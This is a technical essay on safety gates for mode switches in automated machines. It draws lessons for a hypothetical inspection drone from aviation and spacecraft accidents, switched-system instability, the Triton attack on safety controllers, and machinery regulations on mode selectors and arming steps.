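The investigators were more certain about which mode was active than about why. The flight recorders did not store the mode, so the Commission simulated the descent in both modes. The autopilot eases the nose back up shortly before the aircraft reaches its target descent rate. For a target of 3,300 feet per minute in vertical speed mode, this should begin at 2,250 feet per minute. In angle mode, even the steepest angle the crew could select, 9.9 degrees, would make it begin at about 1,965. The recording shows it beginning at roughly 2,250, so the Commission concluded that vertical speed mode was almost certainly active.

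In *Direct Causes of the Accident* (1993), the Commission says it could not establish the reason for the high rate "with any degree of certainty". It considered two kinds of human error quite probable. The crew may have believed that the autopilot was in angle mode, because they forgot to change it or pressed the wrong button. Or the captain may have known that it was in vertical speed mode and set the "33" from his briefing without thinking about the units. The Commission thought a fault in the control panel very improbable but did not rule it out.

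A clamp would not have helped, because vertical speed mode accepted rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute, and 3,300 was well inside that range. A tighter limit only triggered a warning, turning the vertical speed display amber if the aircraft was descending faster than 2,000 feet per minute within 2,500 feet of the ground. According to the Commission's reconstruction, the display was amber for about the last 40 seconds, and the crew did not react. An autopilot that enforced this limit would have slowed the descent to 2,000 feet per minute, still more than twice the intended rate. That might have gained some time, but nobody can say whether it would have saved the aircraft.

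A default-deny rule that checked only modes would not have prevented the accident. Vertical speed mode was certified, and any allowlist would have included the normal transition from level flight to a descent in that mode. A narrower list might have worked. Under Air Inter's own procedure for this type of approach, crews were to select angle mode before the final turn. If software had enforced the procedure and refused a descent in vertical speed mode, the aircraft would have stayed level at 5,000 feet, more than 2,000 feet above the crash site. But the software would have had to identify which approach the crew was flying, and pilots have legitimate uses for vertical speed mode.

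The A320 had one protection against this kind of error. When the pilot changed modes, the autopilot replaced the old target with whatever the aircraft was doing at that moment, so a "33" could not carry over from one mode to the other. According to the Commission's leading explanations, the captain set the number afterwards, so the protection did not apply.

In *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993), the Commission recommended, among other changes, showing the target value unambiguously in its current units. It also wanted the target on the main flight display, where pilots were taught to check their selections. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airbus A320-111* reports that the window later showed a vertical speed of this size in full, as "-3300".

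The drone can go further because most of its requesters send messages instead of turning a knob. A message can contain the number, its unit and the mode the sender believes is active. If a ground station sends "3.3 degrees" while the drone is in a mode that takes metres a second, the gate refuses the value. A knob cannot provide this protection because the panel supplies the unit and the computer receives no indication of which mode the pilot believes is active.

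### Two stable modes that are unstable together

So far, each mode has been safe as long as the numbers in it were right. Switching itself can also cause trouble, as a standard example from control theory demonstrates. Michael Branicky published it in 1998, and similar examples appear in textbooks such as Daniel Liberzon's *Switching in Systems and Control* (2003). The example has two modes and two quantities, *x* and *y*, which measure how far the machine is from its target. In each mode, a matrix gives the rates at which *x* and *y* change:

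- Mode 1, with *A*₁ = [[−1, 10], [−100, −1]], so *x* changes at −*x* + 10*y* and *y* at −100*x* − *y*.
- Mode 2, with *A*₂ = [[−1, 100], [−10, −1]], so *x* changes at −*x* + 100*y* and *y* at −10*x* − *y*.

Both matrices have the eigenvalues −1 ± 31.6*i*. The negative real part means the machine approaches its target, and the imaginary part means it circles on the way. Each circuit takes 2π / 31.6 ≈ 0.199 seconds and multiplies the distance to the target by e^(−0.199) ≈ 0.82. An engineer who tested either mode alone would see the machine settle within a few seconds.

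The machine now switches modes according to its position, using mode 1 when *x* and *y* have opposite signs (quadrants 2 and 4) and mode 2 when they have the same sign (quadrants 1 and 3). The result follows from the shape of the paths. Without the steady shrinking, mode 1 keeps 10*x*² + *y*² constant, so its path is an ellipse √10 times as tall as it is wide. Mode 2 keeps *x*² + 10*y*² constant, so its ellipse is √10 times as wide as it is tall. Both modes move the machine clockwise.

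The machine starts at *x* = 1 and *y* = 0 and moves down into quadrant 4, where mode 1 takes it along the tall ellipse from a distance of 1 on the horizontal axis to √10 ≈ 3.16 on the vertical axis. In quadrant 3, mode 2 takes it along the wide ellipse and multiplies the distance by √10 again. Quadrants 2 and 1 repeat the pattern. Over a full turn, the four quadrants multiply the distance by (√10)⁴ = 100 and the steady shrinking multiplies it by 0.82, so after a fifth of a second the machine is 82 times as far from its target as when it started.

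If the engineer swaps the two modes, which changes only when the switches happen, the distance shrinks by a factor of √10 in each quadrant and the machine reaches its target much faster than in either mode alone.

Branicky chose these two matrices to make the effect plain, but other systems can behave the same way. *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) notes that a system can be unstable even when all its subsystems are stable, and distinguishes switching that depends on the state, as here, from switching that depends on time. A drone has both kinds, because a failsafe responds to a reading while a pilot can send commands at any time.

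Testing blends of the two modes would not reveal the problem either, because every weighted average of *A*₁ and *A*₂ is stable. *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* (2025) explains that for systems like this one, stability of all such averages is necessary but not sufficient for stability under arbitrary switching. As its title states, even stability under every repeating pattern of switches is not sufficient.

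A default-deny authorisation gate that checks only pairs of modes would accept every switch in Branicky's example, because both modes are certified and both transitions would be on the allowed list. It would therefore not stop the machine from diverging. Something similar could begin on a real drone when a gust pushes a sensor reading back and forth across a threshold and the software alternates between two modes many times a second.

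The usual remedy is a minimum dwell time, a period that the machine must spend in a mode before it may switch again. In the example, the distance after *t* seconds in either mode is at most √10 · e^(−*t*) times its starting value. The factor √10 is the most that the shape of the ellipse can increase the distance, and e^(−*t*) is the steady shrinking. The distance is therefore certain to have fallen after ln √10 ≈ 1.15 seconds, whereas the unstable rule switches every 0.05 seconds. If the machine stays in each mode for at least 1.2 seconds, every stay reduces the distance by about 5 per cent or more, whatever the order of the switches.

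The gate can enforce the dwell time as a guard by counting the time since the last switch as part of the drone's state. The guard should not apply to switches into RETURN or LAND, because delaying an emergency landing would be dangerous. In the example, exempting an occasional emergency switch does little harm, because each early switch can increase the distance by at most a factor of 3.16 and the instability requires one early switch after another. The engineers still have to leave room for that increase and prevent the drone from immediately switching back out of the emergency mode.

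### An envelope for each entry

The drone needs both an allowlist of modes and numerical limits, because they protect against different dangers. Each allowed mode should have its own limits. The figures here are invented.

| From | To | Requester | Number and unit | Envelope | Minimum time in the old mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | MISSION | Operator | Route speed, metres a second | 1 to 8; height at least 15 metres | 3 seconds |
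| HOLD | OFFBOARD | Supervisor | Speed in any direction, metres a second | 0 to 2; height at least 10 metres | 5 seconds |
| MISSION | RETURN | Operator, pilot or battery failsafe | Height of the flight home, metres | 30 to 60 | None |
| RETURN | LAND | Pilot or battery failsafe | Rate of descent, metres a second | 0.3 to 1.5 | None |

The gate has to look up the mode before it checks any number, because the limits depend on the mode. A value of 5 is an acceptable speed in MISSION, too fast in OFFBOARD and far too low as a height for the flight home. Once the gate accepts a switch, a clamp or a safety filter enforces the new mode's limits until the next switch. If a mode's entry has no limits, the drone should refuse to arm until someone adds them.

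If the envelope is attached to the entry instead of the mode, it can depend on who requests the switch and which mode the drone is leaving. The engineers could add a second HOLD to OFFBOARD entry for a trainee, with a maximum speed of half a metre a second. They might also give LAND a slower descent when the drone enters it from OFFBOARD, because the other computer could have left the drone close to a wall.

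A safety filter guarantees that the drone stays inside the filter's safe set only if it starts there, and the new mode's envelope may be smaller than the old one's. A drone flying a route at 8 metres a second is outside the envelope for OFFBOARD, so it has to brake before the guarantee applies. It can do this by switching to HOLD first, if the minimum time in HOLD is long enough for it to stop.

Neither check can replace the other. If the signal that CALIBRATE sends to the motors were limited to, say, half power, it would satisfy any clamp, but entering the mode in flight would still bring the drone down.

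## Permitted modes entered at the wrong moment

An allowlist can block CALIBRATE in flight because no flight needs it. Other mode changes are necessary but can be fatal at the wrong moment. The drone has to stop its motors at the end of every landing, but it must not stop them 40 metres above a bridge. Its engineers can't leave the motor stop off the allowlist, so they have to rely on a guard to block it in flight.

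The guard *g*(*m*, *m′*, *x*) depends on the machine's true state *x*, but the software has only an estimate, *x̂*, calculated from sensor readings. The gate therefore accepts a dangerous transition whenever the guard is true for *x̂* and false for *x*. This can happen under either default-deny or default-allow, because both accept a certified transition whose guard appears to hold.

### China Airlines 140: a go-around during a landing

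On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996) traces the accident to a change into go-around mode, in which the aircraft abandons a landing by adding thrust and climbing away.

The guard on this transition checked only that the slats and flaps on the wings were extended to at least 15 degrees. The crew had extended them for landing, so the condition was met and the reading was correct, but the request was a mistake. At about 1,070 feet the first officer, who was flying by hand, accidentally triggered the GO lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever and moves in the same direction as fingers closing around that knob.

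The thrust rose and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage go-around mode. Thirteen seconds after the lever moved, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots, probably to get back to the approach path. Investigators could not establish which pilot did so. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend.

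On this aircraft, the push moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, but the autopilot kept control of the tailplane itself, which has about three times their area. Over about 18 seconds, the autopilot tilted the tailplane from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to the nose-up limit, and no warning alerted the crew.

The mode logic did block one transition. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, and the investigators think that the crew tried to leave it by pressing only the LAND button. That button could not cancel a go-around until the pilots had selected other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance, and the manual did not explain this properly.

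The first officer then switched the autopilots off, but the tailplane did not move. Eight seconds later an automatic protection called alpha floor increased the thrust, as it should when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Its guard also had correct data, but with the tailplane so far out of position, the extra thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over and tried to land, then chose to go around. The nose rose to more than 50 degrees, the aircraft stalled, and it hit the ground 100 seconds after the first officer touched the lever.

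A default-deny table would have permitted the go-around, the autopilots and alpha floor. Any allowlist for an airliner has to permit a go-around during an approach, because that is how a crew escapes from a bad landing. The aircraft needed a rule that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot pushed hard against it. In June 1993, after similar incidents in 1985, 1989 and 1991, Airbus had offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot in go-around mode if the force on the wheel exceeded 15 kilograms and the aircraft was more than 400 feet above the ground. All the harmful tailplane movement happened above that height, and the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission considers that the modification would have prevented the dangerous condition.

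Airbus had classed the change as "Recommended", and China Airlines planned to make it when the flight control computers next needed repair. None of them needed repair before the accident. Afterwards, the French authority gave airlines 24 months to make the change and the American authority gave them 60 days, according to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission.

### How often pilots lose track of the mode

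Flight Safety Foundation (2008) describes Nagoya as the accident that people cite most often for drawing attention to mode confusion, in which a pilot expects one behaviour from the automation while its active mode produces another. Nadine Sarter and David Woods were already studying the problem. Their *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation* collected reported and observed difficulties with the flight management system, the computer pilots use to program a route. Pilots described being surprised by uncommanded mode changes, which happened when the aircraft reached a target or a protection activated. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, added an experiment on how well pilots understood the system and tracked what it was doing.

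The Flight Safety Foundation article cites Boeing research in which 30 to 40 per cent of the changes on the mode display went undetected, although a green box appeared briefly around each one. *Automation Surprise*, an aviation news item, reports Joris Field's survey of 145 airline pilots, who each experienced an average of two mode confusion events a year. For a pilot who makes 200 flights a year, that is one flight in a hundred.

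The figures measure different things. Many missed display changes do no harm, because the aircraft does what the pilot wanted anyway. The survey probably undercounts events, since pilots can report only confusion they later noticed.

Nancy Leveson and colleagues took up the design side in *Analyzing Software Specifications for Mode Confusion Potential* (1997). They did not measure how often pilots err, but listed features of mode logic that invite mistakes, so that engineers can search a specification for them before anyone flies it. Several of the features apply to Nagoya:

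- **Inconsistent behaviour.** A hard push on the wheel disconnected the A300's autopilot in most modes, but not in go-around mode or the last stage of an automatic landing.
- **Limits on the operator's authority.** The switch that normally moves the tailplane did nothing while the autopilot was on. The cockpit recorder picked up what sounded like three attempts to use it.
- **Indirect mode changes.** Alpha floor changed the thrust without any request from the crew.
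- **Poor feedback.** Nothing actively alerted the crew to the tailplane's movement.

Their list also includes displays that are easy to misread, such as the one in the Air Inter cockpit.

A guard on the aircraft's state cannot detect any of this, because that state does not include the pilot's understanding. Unlike the drone's messages, a lever cannot convey which mode its user believes is active. At Nagoya, the force on the wheel was the best available evidence of what the pilot wanted, and the autopilot did not use it.

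### Mars Polar Lander: a touchdown signal from the wrong phase

NASA lost contact with Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, when it was due to land. The suspected cause is the switch from powered descent to engines off, which every successful landing needs.

Each of Mars Polar Lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that detected contact with the ground. According to the JPL Special Review Board's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), the software read the sensors 100 times a second and registered a touchdown when one leg gave two positive readings in a row. It could shut down the engines in response only after the lander had descended to 40 metres.

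The legs unfolded much earlier, more than a kilometre up, and the jolt could trip a sensor. In tests of the legs, most of these false signals lasted long enough to count as two readings. The software stored the result, and no instruction cleared it before the lander reached 40 metres. The guard's two conditions, low altitude and touchdown, then both appeared to be met, but the touchdown signal dated from the unfolding of the legs. The lander's system requirements had ruled out using the sensor data until the end of the descent, but the software requirements did not mention the false signals, and the programmers did not allow for them.

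At 40 metres the lander would have been falling at about 13 metres a second. With the engines off and Martian gravity at 3.7 metres a second squared, it would have hit the ground at √(13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40) ≈ 22 metres a second, instead of the planned 2.4. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions* gives the same speed, as about 50 miles an hour.

An early shutdown is the most probable cause of the lander's loss, but nobody has confirmed it because the lander sent no data during its descent. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* records that the board found "compelling evidence" for an early shutdown but could not rule out other failures, such as an unsurvivable landing site or a collision with the lander's own parachute.

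If the board is right, a default-deny table would have accepted the shutdown. The drone's rule that a condition counts as true only if its data are recent comes closer to a remedy. But it would also have failed if it checked only the age of the latest reading, because the software was taking fresh readings 100 times a second. The rule would have had to check the age of the stored conclusion that a leg had touched down.

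### Schiaparelli: a lander below the ground

Schiaparelli, a European craft built to test landing on Mars, crashed there on 19 October 2016. It sent data during its descent, so investigators could reconstruct the sequence in detail. *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the inquiry report by the inspector general of the European Space Agency (ESA), gives the times and conditions of each step.

| Seconds after the parachute command | What the software did | Condition |
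|---|---|---|
| 40 | Dropped the front heat shield | Timer |
| 56 | Switched on the radar | Timer |
| 83 | Began to use the radar for its altitude estimate | Time-out after a failed check |
| 86 | Released the back shell and parachute | Estimated altitude below a limit |
| 88 | Started the thrusters | Back shell released |
| 91 | Stopped the thrusters | Estimated energy below a limit |

The craft was about 3.7 kilometres up when the thrusters stopped. It hit the ground 34 seconds later at about 150 metres a second.

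The guards on the parachute and thrusters depended on an altitude estimate that had gone wrong at the start. The craft worked out which way it was pointing by adding up the rotation its gyroscopes measured. When the parachute inflated, the craft swung faster than the instrument could register. The instrument flagged that it had reached its maximum, and while the flag was up, the software kept adding the maximum rate, although the craft was swinging back and forth. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), this lasted about one second. By the end, the estimated direction was wrong by about 165 degrees, which would have meant the craft was almost upside down.

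The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which at the same rate would have produced an error of about 2.5 degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded with an error that small.

The radar measured the distance to the ground correctly. The software converted this distance to an altitude by multiplying it by the cosine of the craft's estimated tilt. The estimated tilt was 165 degrees, which has a cosine of −0.97, so a true altitude of 3.7 kilometres became about −3.6 kilometres, far below the limit for releasing the parachute.

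The thrusters were due to stop when the craft's kinetic plus potential energy per kilogram, ½*v*² + *gh*, was low enough. With an assumed speed of 100 metres a second and an altitude of −3,600 metres, the sum is 5,000 − 13,300 = −8,300 joules per kilogram, which is below any sensible limit. The software stopped the thrusters as soon as their control logic allowed. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* says they fired for 3 seconds instead of 30, and the craft then started its ground systems as if it had landed.

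A default-deny table of modes would have accepted all of these steps, because they were part of the planned landing and came in the planned order. But at one point the software applied a kind of default-allow. It checked the radar's measurements against those from the gyroscopes and accelerometers, and the check failed for more than 5 seconds. The software then used the radar anyway, because the designers had reasoned that no landing was possible without it.

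The designers were right that refusing the radar would also have lost the craft, but they planned for a faulty radar and failed to plan for a faulty estimate of orientation. The radar was receiving echoes from the surface, which it could not have done if the craft had been upside down. Tolker-Nielsen reports the inquiry board's view that the radar could have supplied the craft's orientation relative to the vertical, and that a soft landing might still have been possible with suitable backup modes.

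### What better guards cost

Clearing old signals is the simplest of the remedies. On Mars Polar Lander, the software could have erased the stored touchdown signal when the 40-metre check began and required new readings. But if a lander is lower than its altitude estimate, it may hit a hill before the check begins. The software could then erase the only clear touchdown signal and leave the engines running, which can tip the lander over. The software should therefore test whether the legs are in contact now, as well as wait for a new signal.

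Plausibility limits reject values that cannot be true. The Schiaparelli inquiry recommended checking that altitude is never negative, that it does not jump from 3.7 kilometres to below zero in one second, and that the craft does not accelerate downwards faster than gravity allows. Either altitude check would have exposed the error. But limits based on predictions are less reliable than limits based on physics. Before the flight, the project's simulations underestimated how violently the parachute would swing the craft, so a limit based on them might have rejected a true measurement of the swing.

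Even a physical limit depends on how the quantity is measured. The inspection drone measures height from its take-off point. If it takes off from a bridge deck and lands on the riverbank, its height is correctly negative, and a check that rejects negative heights, copied from a Mars lander, would stop it from switching its motors off.

Conditions on time and phase use evidence that was available on both landers. Schiaparelli stopped its thrusters 71 seconds before the expected landing, so a rule that forbade this until shortly before that time would have prevented it. However, such a rule assumes a roughly normal descent. If a craft falls faster than planned, it may reach the ground before the rule allows the engines to stop. A phase condition would not have helped at Nagoya, because crews most need a go-around during an approach.

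Independent evidence protects against a wider range of errors but costs more. Suppose a drone has two sensors that detect landing, and each gives a false alarm on 1 flight in 1,000. If the false alarms are unrelated, both sensors will be wrong on 1 flight in a million. If one false alarm in ten comes from something that affects both, such as a hard jolt, both will be wrong on about 1 flight in 10,000, a hundred times as often. If the drone requires both sensors to agree, its motors also keep running whenever either one misses a real landing. If each misses 1 landing in 100, this happens on about 2 per cent of flights. These figures are invented, but requiring two sensors to agree generally reduces false alarms and increases missed detections.

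Separate instruments do not guarantee independent evidence. Schiaparelli's software calculated altitude by multiplying the radar's output by an estimate of direction from the gyroscopes, so a single error made the altitude wrong. To check the altitude, the software needed a comparison that did not use the estimated direction.

Extra equipment also adds cost and weight. Tolker-Nielsen says that a constant shortage of funds led the Schiaparelli project to replace duplicate electronics with a single set. The Los Angeles Times reports that an outside panel estimated NASA's failed Mars missions were underfunded by about 30 per cent.

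On a crewed aircraft, force on the controls can serve as independent evidence about the request, as in the Airbus modification. If the force threshold is low, a pilot could disconnect the autopilot by accidentally leaning on the wheel. An Eastern Air Lines jet crashed in Florida in 1972 after someone in the cockpit probably nudged the control column and released the autopilot's hold on altitude while the crew were busy with a faulty light. A high threshold makes accidental disconnection less likely but leaves a pilot fighting the autopilot for longer. The Airbus modification also applied only above 400 feet in go-around mode, so the pilot and autopilot could still work against each other below that height. The NTSB asked for disconnection at any height and in any mode.

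The drone's engineers can limit these drawbacks by requiring the most evidence only for steps that can't be undone. An unnecessary RETURN wastes a flight, but the pilot can cancel it, so an ordinary guard is enough. Stopping the motors in the air can't be undone at most heights. The table of 14 transitions omits this step because it happens at the end of LAND, and the engineers should add an entry for it with its own guard. The values below are invented.

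| Condition for stopping the motors | Error that it catches | When it wrongly keeps the motors running |
|---|---|---|
| LAND has been active for 2 seconds, and only contact signals since then count | A jolt earlier in the flight | The pilot selected LAND just above the ground and the only contact signal came at once |
| The estimated height has not jumped by more than 3 metres in the last second | A sudden fault in the height estimate | The satellite signal returns and corrects an old error |
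| A downward distance sensor reads less than 0.2 metres | A wrong height estimate | The drone is standing on tall grass |
| Low thrust and no vertical movement for 1 second | A faulty contact or distance sensor | Gusts keep rocking the drone on the ground |

The gate requires all four conditions and treats a condition as false if its reading is missing. If it wrongly refuses to stop the motors, the drone sits on the ground with its propellers turning, which is dangerous for anyone who walks up to it. The crew can keep people away and try again, but they can do nothing for a drone that has stopped its motors at 40 metres. A Mars lander has no crew there to try again, and engines that keep running after touchdown may turn it over, so its engineers have less freedom to add conditions.

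## Key switches, arming steps and second approvals

The flight software evaluates all four conditions in the guard on stopping the drone's motors. If the same software also requests the stop, one fault can produce both a false request and the false readings that justify it. For the most dangerous mode changes, engineers therefore require part of the authorisation to come from outside the software that makes the request.

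### Asking and granting

If the computer steering the drone in OFFBOARD mode can also edit the allowlist, it can add any transition to the list, and a default-deny gate would then accept its request for that transition.

Treating each edit to the list as a separate command doesn't solve the problem, because another program still has to accept that command. The final check has to come from something that the requesting software cannot change, such as a circuit or another person.

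SPARTA describes attacks that alter the code or policy tables a spacecraft uses to check commands, so that it accepts commands it should refuse. The spacecraft may still send normal-looking acknowledgements, and in some cases it starts rejecting commands from its legitimate operators.

### Physical keys

A key switch can stop a mistaken or malicious command that arrives over a network, but how well it does so depends on what it is connected to. If the drone's switch only sends its position to the flight software, faulty software can misread or ignore it. Many memory chips have a write-protect pin, and if the switch controls both that pin and the circuit that starts the loading program, no radio message can begin an update while the key is out.

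The key shows that somebody was at the machine, but it does not identify the sender of a command. While the key is turned, the drone may accept new firmware from anything that can reach it. Technicians also leave keys turned when they expect to return the next day, because this saves them a trip and a form.

### Triton, 2017: a key left in the program position

A petrochemical plant in the Middle East had this problem in 2017. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), attackers used the Triton malware against the plant's safety controllers in June and again in August. The controllers belonged to a safety instrumented system, the equipment that shuts a plant down in an emergency. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

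The controllers were Triconex Tricons, made by Schneider Electric, with a key switch on the front that protects their memory. According to *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, the attack needed access to the safety network and a switch in the "PROGRAM" position. In Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, Schneider Electric's Kling describes a series of mistakes by the customer and says the key left in program mode was probably the most significant. A manufacturer has reason to stress its customer's mistakes, but the advisory also suggests that the key was in program mode, because the attack required it and the attackers did get their software onto the controllers.

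The plant shut down safely because several controllers detected an anomaly caused by the attackers' programming errors. The investigation of the shutdown uncovered the intrusion. Until then, the attackers had been able to control the safety system remotely. The FBI warns that if the plant had entered a dangerous state, it could have led to serious damage and deaths.

A default-deny rule would have blocked the change. The controller had one, since its key switch had positions that protected the program, but somebody had in effect turned the rule off. Turning the key back would still have left some risk. If engineers need the program position for 4 hours a year, keeping the key in a protected position the rest of the time cuts the exposure from 8,760 hours a year to 4, but attackers already inside the network can wait for those 4 hours.

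Official advice concentrates on noticing an open switch. The FBI recommends a formal procedure for changing key positions, regular key audits, and an alarm on operators' screens whenever the switch is in the program position. A Canadian Centre for Cyber Security alert also calls for the alarm and tells owners to remove and secure the key. Schneider Electric's *Triconex Models 3009 MP and TCM 4351B* (2021) repeats the warning for later models, advising owners to keep the switch in the "RUN" or "REMOTE" position unless they are reprogramming the system. American agencies were still giving similar advice in 2026. Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code* reproduces their alert, which tells owners of Rockwell Automation controllers to put the physical mode switch in the run position. The repeated warnings suggest that open switches are common, although none of these notices reports how many there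 are.

MITRE's *Authorization Enforcement* (2020), guidance from an American non-profit organisation that catalogues cyberattacks, addresses user identity, which a key does not establish. The current version, revised in May 2026, advises that industrial controllers let only authenticated users who need to change the operating mode, such as engineers and field technicians, do so. It recommends preferably attaching permissions to roles, which takes less work to manage across many devices, and adds that physical keys can also limit unauthorised changes. A separate entry on firmware update mode advises restricting updates to authorised individuals.

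MITRE presents roles and keys as separate measures, but the drone's engineers could require both for UPDATE, so that neither a stolen password nor a forgotten key would be enough on its own. The same guidance limits changes to alarm settings to authorised staff. This matters here because the alarm for an open switch is the main defence against forgetting it, and an intruder who can change the settings could silence it.

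### Windows that close by themselves

An alarm still depends on somebody responding, but a maintenance window ends the permission automatically, like the drone's ten-minute limit on CALIBRATE. SPARTA adds that a spacecraft should record each time such a window opens or closes, so that staff can find out who keeps opening it.

People defeat an authorisation window by making it too long or by writing a script that renews it. If every calibration takes twelve minutes, a technician with a ten-minute window will soon write such a script. Engineers should base the limit on how long the job actually takes and require someone at the drone to renew it. The timer must also run outside the software that the technician is changing.

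A permission window should control when a job may start, but its expiry should not cut off a job halfway. If the permission for UPDATE expires while the drone is loading firmware, stopping abruptly leaves a partly written program in memory. The drone should finish or undo that update and refuse to begin another.

Factories use a mechanical alternative called a trapped-key interlock, in which one key fits two locks and can be in only one of them at a time. On the drone, the key could connect the battery to the motors when it is in one socket and permit firmware updates when it is in the other. A technician who left it in the update socket would find out before the next flight, because the motors would have no power. At the petrochemical plant, the equipment could run with the key in the wrong position, so normal work did not expose the mistake. The interlock works only if the crew has no spare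 key.

### Choosing a mode with the fence open

Machines often need a special mode because a technician has to work close to moving parts. Section 1.2.5 of Annex III to the European Union's Machinery Regulation covers this case. In the Regulation, a "guard" is a physical barrier such as a fence or cover, not a condition on a transition.

If a machine has several modes that need different protective measures or working procedures, the manufacturer must fit a mode selector that the user can lock in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to a single mode. The chosen mode overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop. The manufacturer may replace the selector with another method, such as a password or badge, that restricts certain functions to certain categories of operator.

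When a job requires the machine to run with a barrier open or a protective device switched off, the selector must impose four conditions simultaneously. The examples are for a welding robot with a technician inside its fence.

| What the selector must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Disable all other control or operating modes | The production computer cannot start a weld |
| Permit hazardous functions only through controls that need sustained action | The arm moves only while the technician holds a button |
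| Permit them only in reduced-risk conditions, and prevent hazards from linked sequences | The arm moves slowly, and the end of one movement does not start the next |
| Prevent anyone from starting them by acting on the machine's sensors, on purpose or not | Walking past the sensor that detects a new part starts nothing |

If a machine cannot meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other protective measures that make the working area safe. The operator must also be able to control the parts he is working on from the place where he adjusts them.

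The first condition is default-deny for modes, so it also covers any mode that a contractor adds later.

Other parts of the Annex limit what a single action can do. Releasing an emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one. Where one control can do several things, the machine must clearly display the action to be performed and, where necessary, require confirmation. A significant change in operating conditions needs a deliberate action on a control, but a machine in automatic mode may make the change without one if this creates no hazard. The safety of automatic changes therefore depends on how well the manufacturer has looked for hazards.

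The sustained action in the table is also called hold-to-run. It protects a technician who falls, drops the control or walks away, because the machine stops when the technician lets go. A frightened person may grip harder instead, so many industrial robots have a three-position enabling switch that permits movement only in the middle position. People tape down simple buttons, and a strap at the right tension can hold even a three-position switch in the middle position.

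Robot makers combine this switch with a speed limit. ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, separates automatic from manual operation. Its 2011 edition limits the tool to 250 millimetres a second in the manual reduced-speed mode. If a technician takes half a second to react, the tool moves 12.5 centimetres in that time, compared with a metre at 2 metres a second. The 2025 edition keeps the separation and adds requirements for cybersecurity where it affects the robot's safety.

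The regular signal that keeps the drone in OFFBOARD is a software form of hold-to-run. A programmer defeats this, perhaps unintentionally, by sending the signal from a separate task that keeps running after the steering program has frozen. The steering program should send the signal itself, after each completed calculation. When the signal stops, the drone should hover, because cutting power would make it fall.

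### Arming, then executing

Some dangerous steps take only an instant, so a control that the operator must keep holding down is no help. Engineers often split such a step into two commands, one to arm the function and one to execute it. The machine rejects the execute command unless it has recently received the arm command.

Arming needs to expire. Suppose that interference or a software fault sends the drone a stray "arm" command once in 1,000 hours on average and, independently, a stray "execute" command equally often. If arming lasts until somebody cancels it, the chance that the drone receives both in that order within 1,000 hours is 1 − 2/*e*, or about 26 per cent. If arming lasts 10 seconds, the chance falls to about 3 in a million. These rates are invented, but the second probability is roughly proportional to the length of the armed period, so a limit of 100 seconds would make it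 about ten times higher.

The calculation assumes that the two commands are unrelated. If one button on the ground station sends both, they act as a single command, and much the same is true if the operator always arms early. The Global Hawk lost in 1999 received both its arm and destruct commands from the wrong test range, so having two steps gave no protection. The pair is more useful if the drone ties the arming to one requester and one transition, and cancels it if the mode changes before the second command.

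The arming step must also be harmless by itself.

### SpaceShipTwo, 2014: the first step was enough

SpaceShipTwo was a piloted rocket plane that Scaled Composites was developing for Virgin Galactic to carry passengers to the edge of space. It broke up over California on 31 October 2014, killing the copilot and seriously injuring the pilot. The control had the same two-step structure, but a person moved the handle, so the accident is not evidence about autonomous software.

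NTSB's *In-Flight Breakup During Test Flight* (2015) describes the feather system, which turned the tail section up 60 degrees to slow and steady the craft on re-entry. One handle unlocked the feather, and another then extended it. Pilots had to move the unlocking handle sideways around a catch and then down, so they were unlikely to move it without noticing.

During the climb, the copilot was supposed to unlock the feather at Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound, but he unlocked it just after Mach 0.8. Between about Mach 0.8 and Mach 1.0, the air pushed the tail upwards with more force than the actuators could resist, so only the locks could hold it down. The feather began to move about a second later, although neither pilot had touched the second handle. The craft broke up about 13 seconds after its release from the carrier aircraft.

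The pilots had to unlock the feather during the climb so that, if a lock jammed, they would find out before Mach 1.8, while they could still shut down the motor and avoid a dangerous re-entry with the feather down. The display therefore warned them if the feather was still locked at Mach 1.5, but nothing warned them against unlocking it too early, and the design did not prevent it.

Scaled Composites had identified uncommanded movement of the feather during the climb as catastrophic. Its analysis assumed that trained pilots would unlock the feather at the right time, which left out the most direct cause, a pilot unlocking it too early. On that assumption, the feather could move only if the actuation systems on both sides failed, and the company calculated a probability that met its target of one in a million. One or both pilots had trained 34 times for this flight in a simulator that did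 not reproduce the consequence of early unlocking. On an earlier powered flight, the unlocked feather had briefly moved by about 0.8 degrees when the air loads exceeded the strength of the actuators.

At the hearing, SpaceNews reports, NTSB member Robert Sumwalt asked, "So why would a single point human failure be acceptable?" The NTSB found that the probable cause was Scaled Composites' failure to consider and protect against a single human error that could destroy the craft. The company had relied on training and procedures, which come last in the usual order of preference in safety engineering cited by the NTSB, after design changes, protective devices and warnings.

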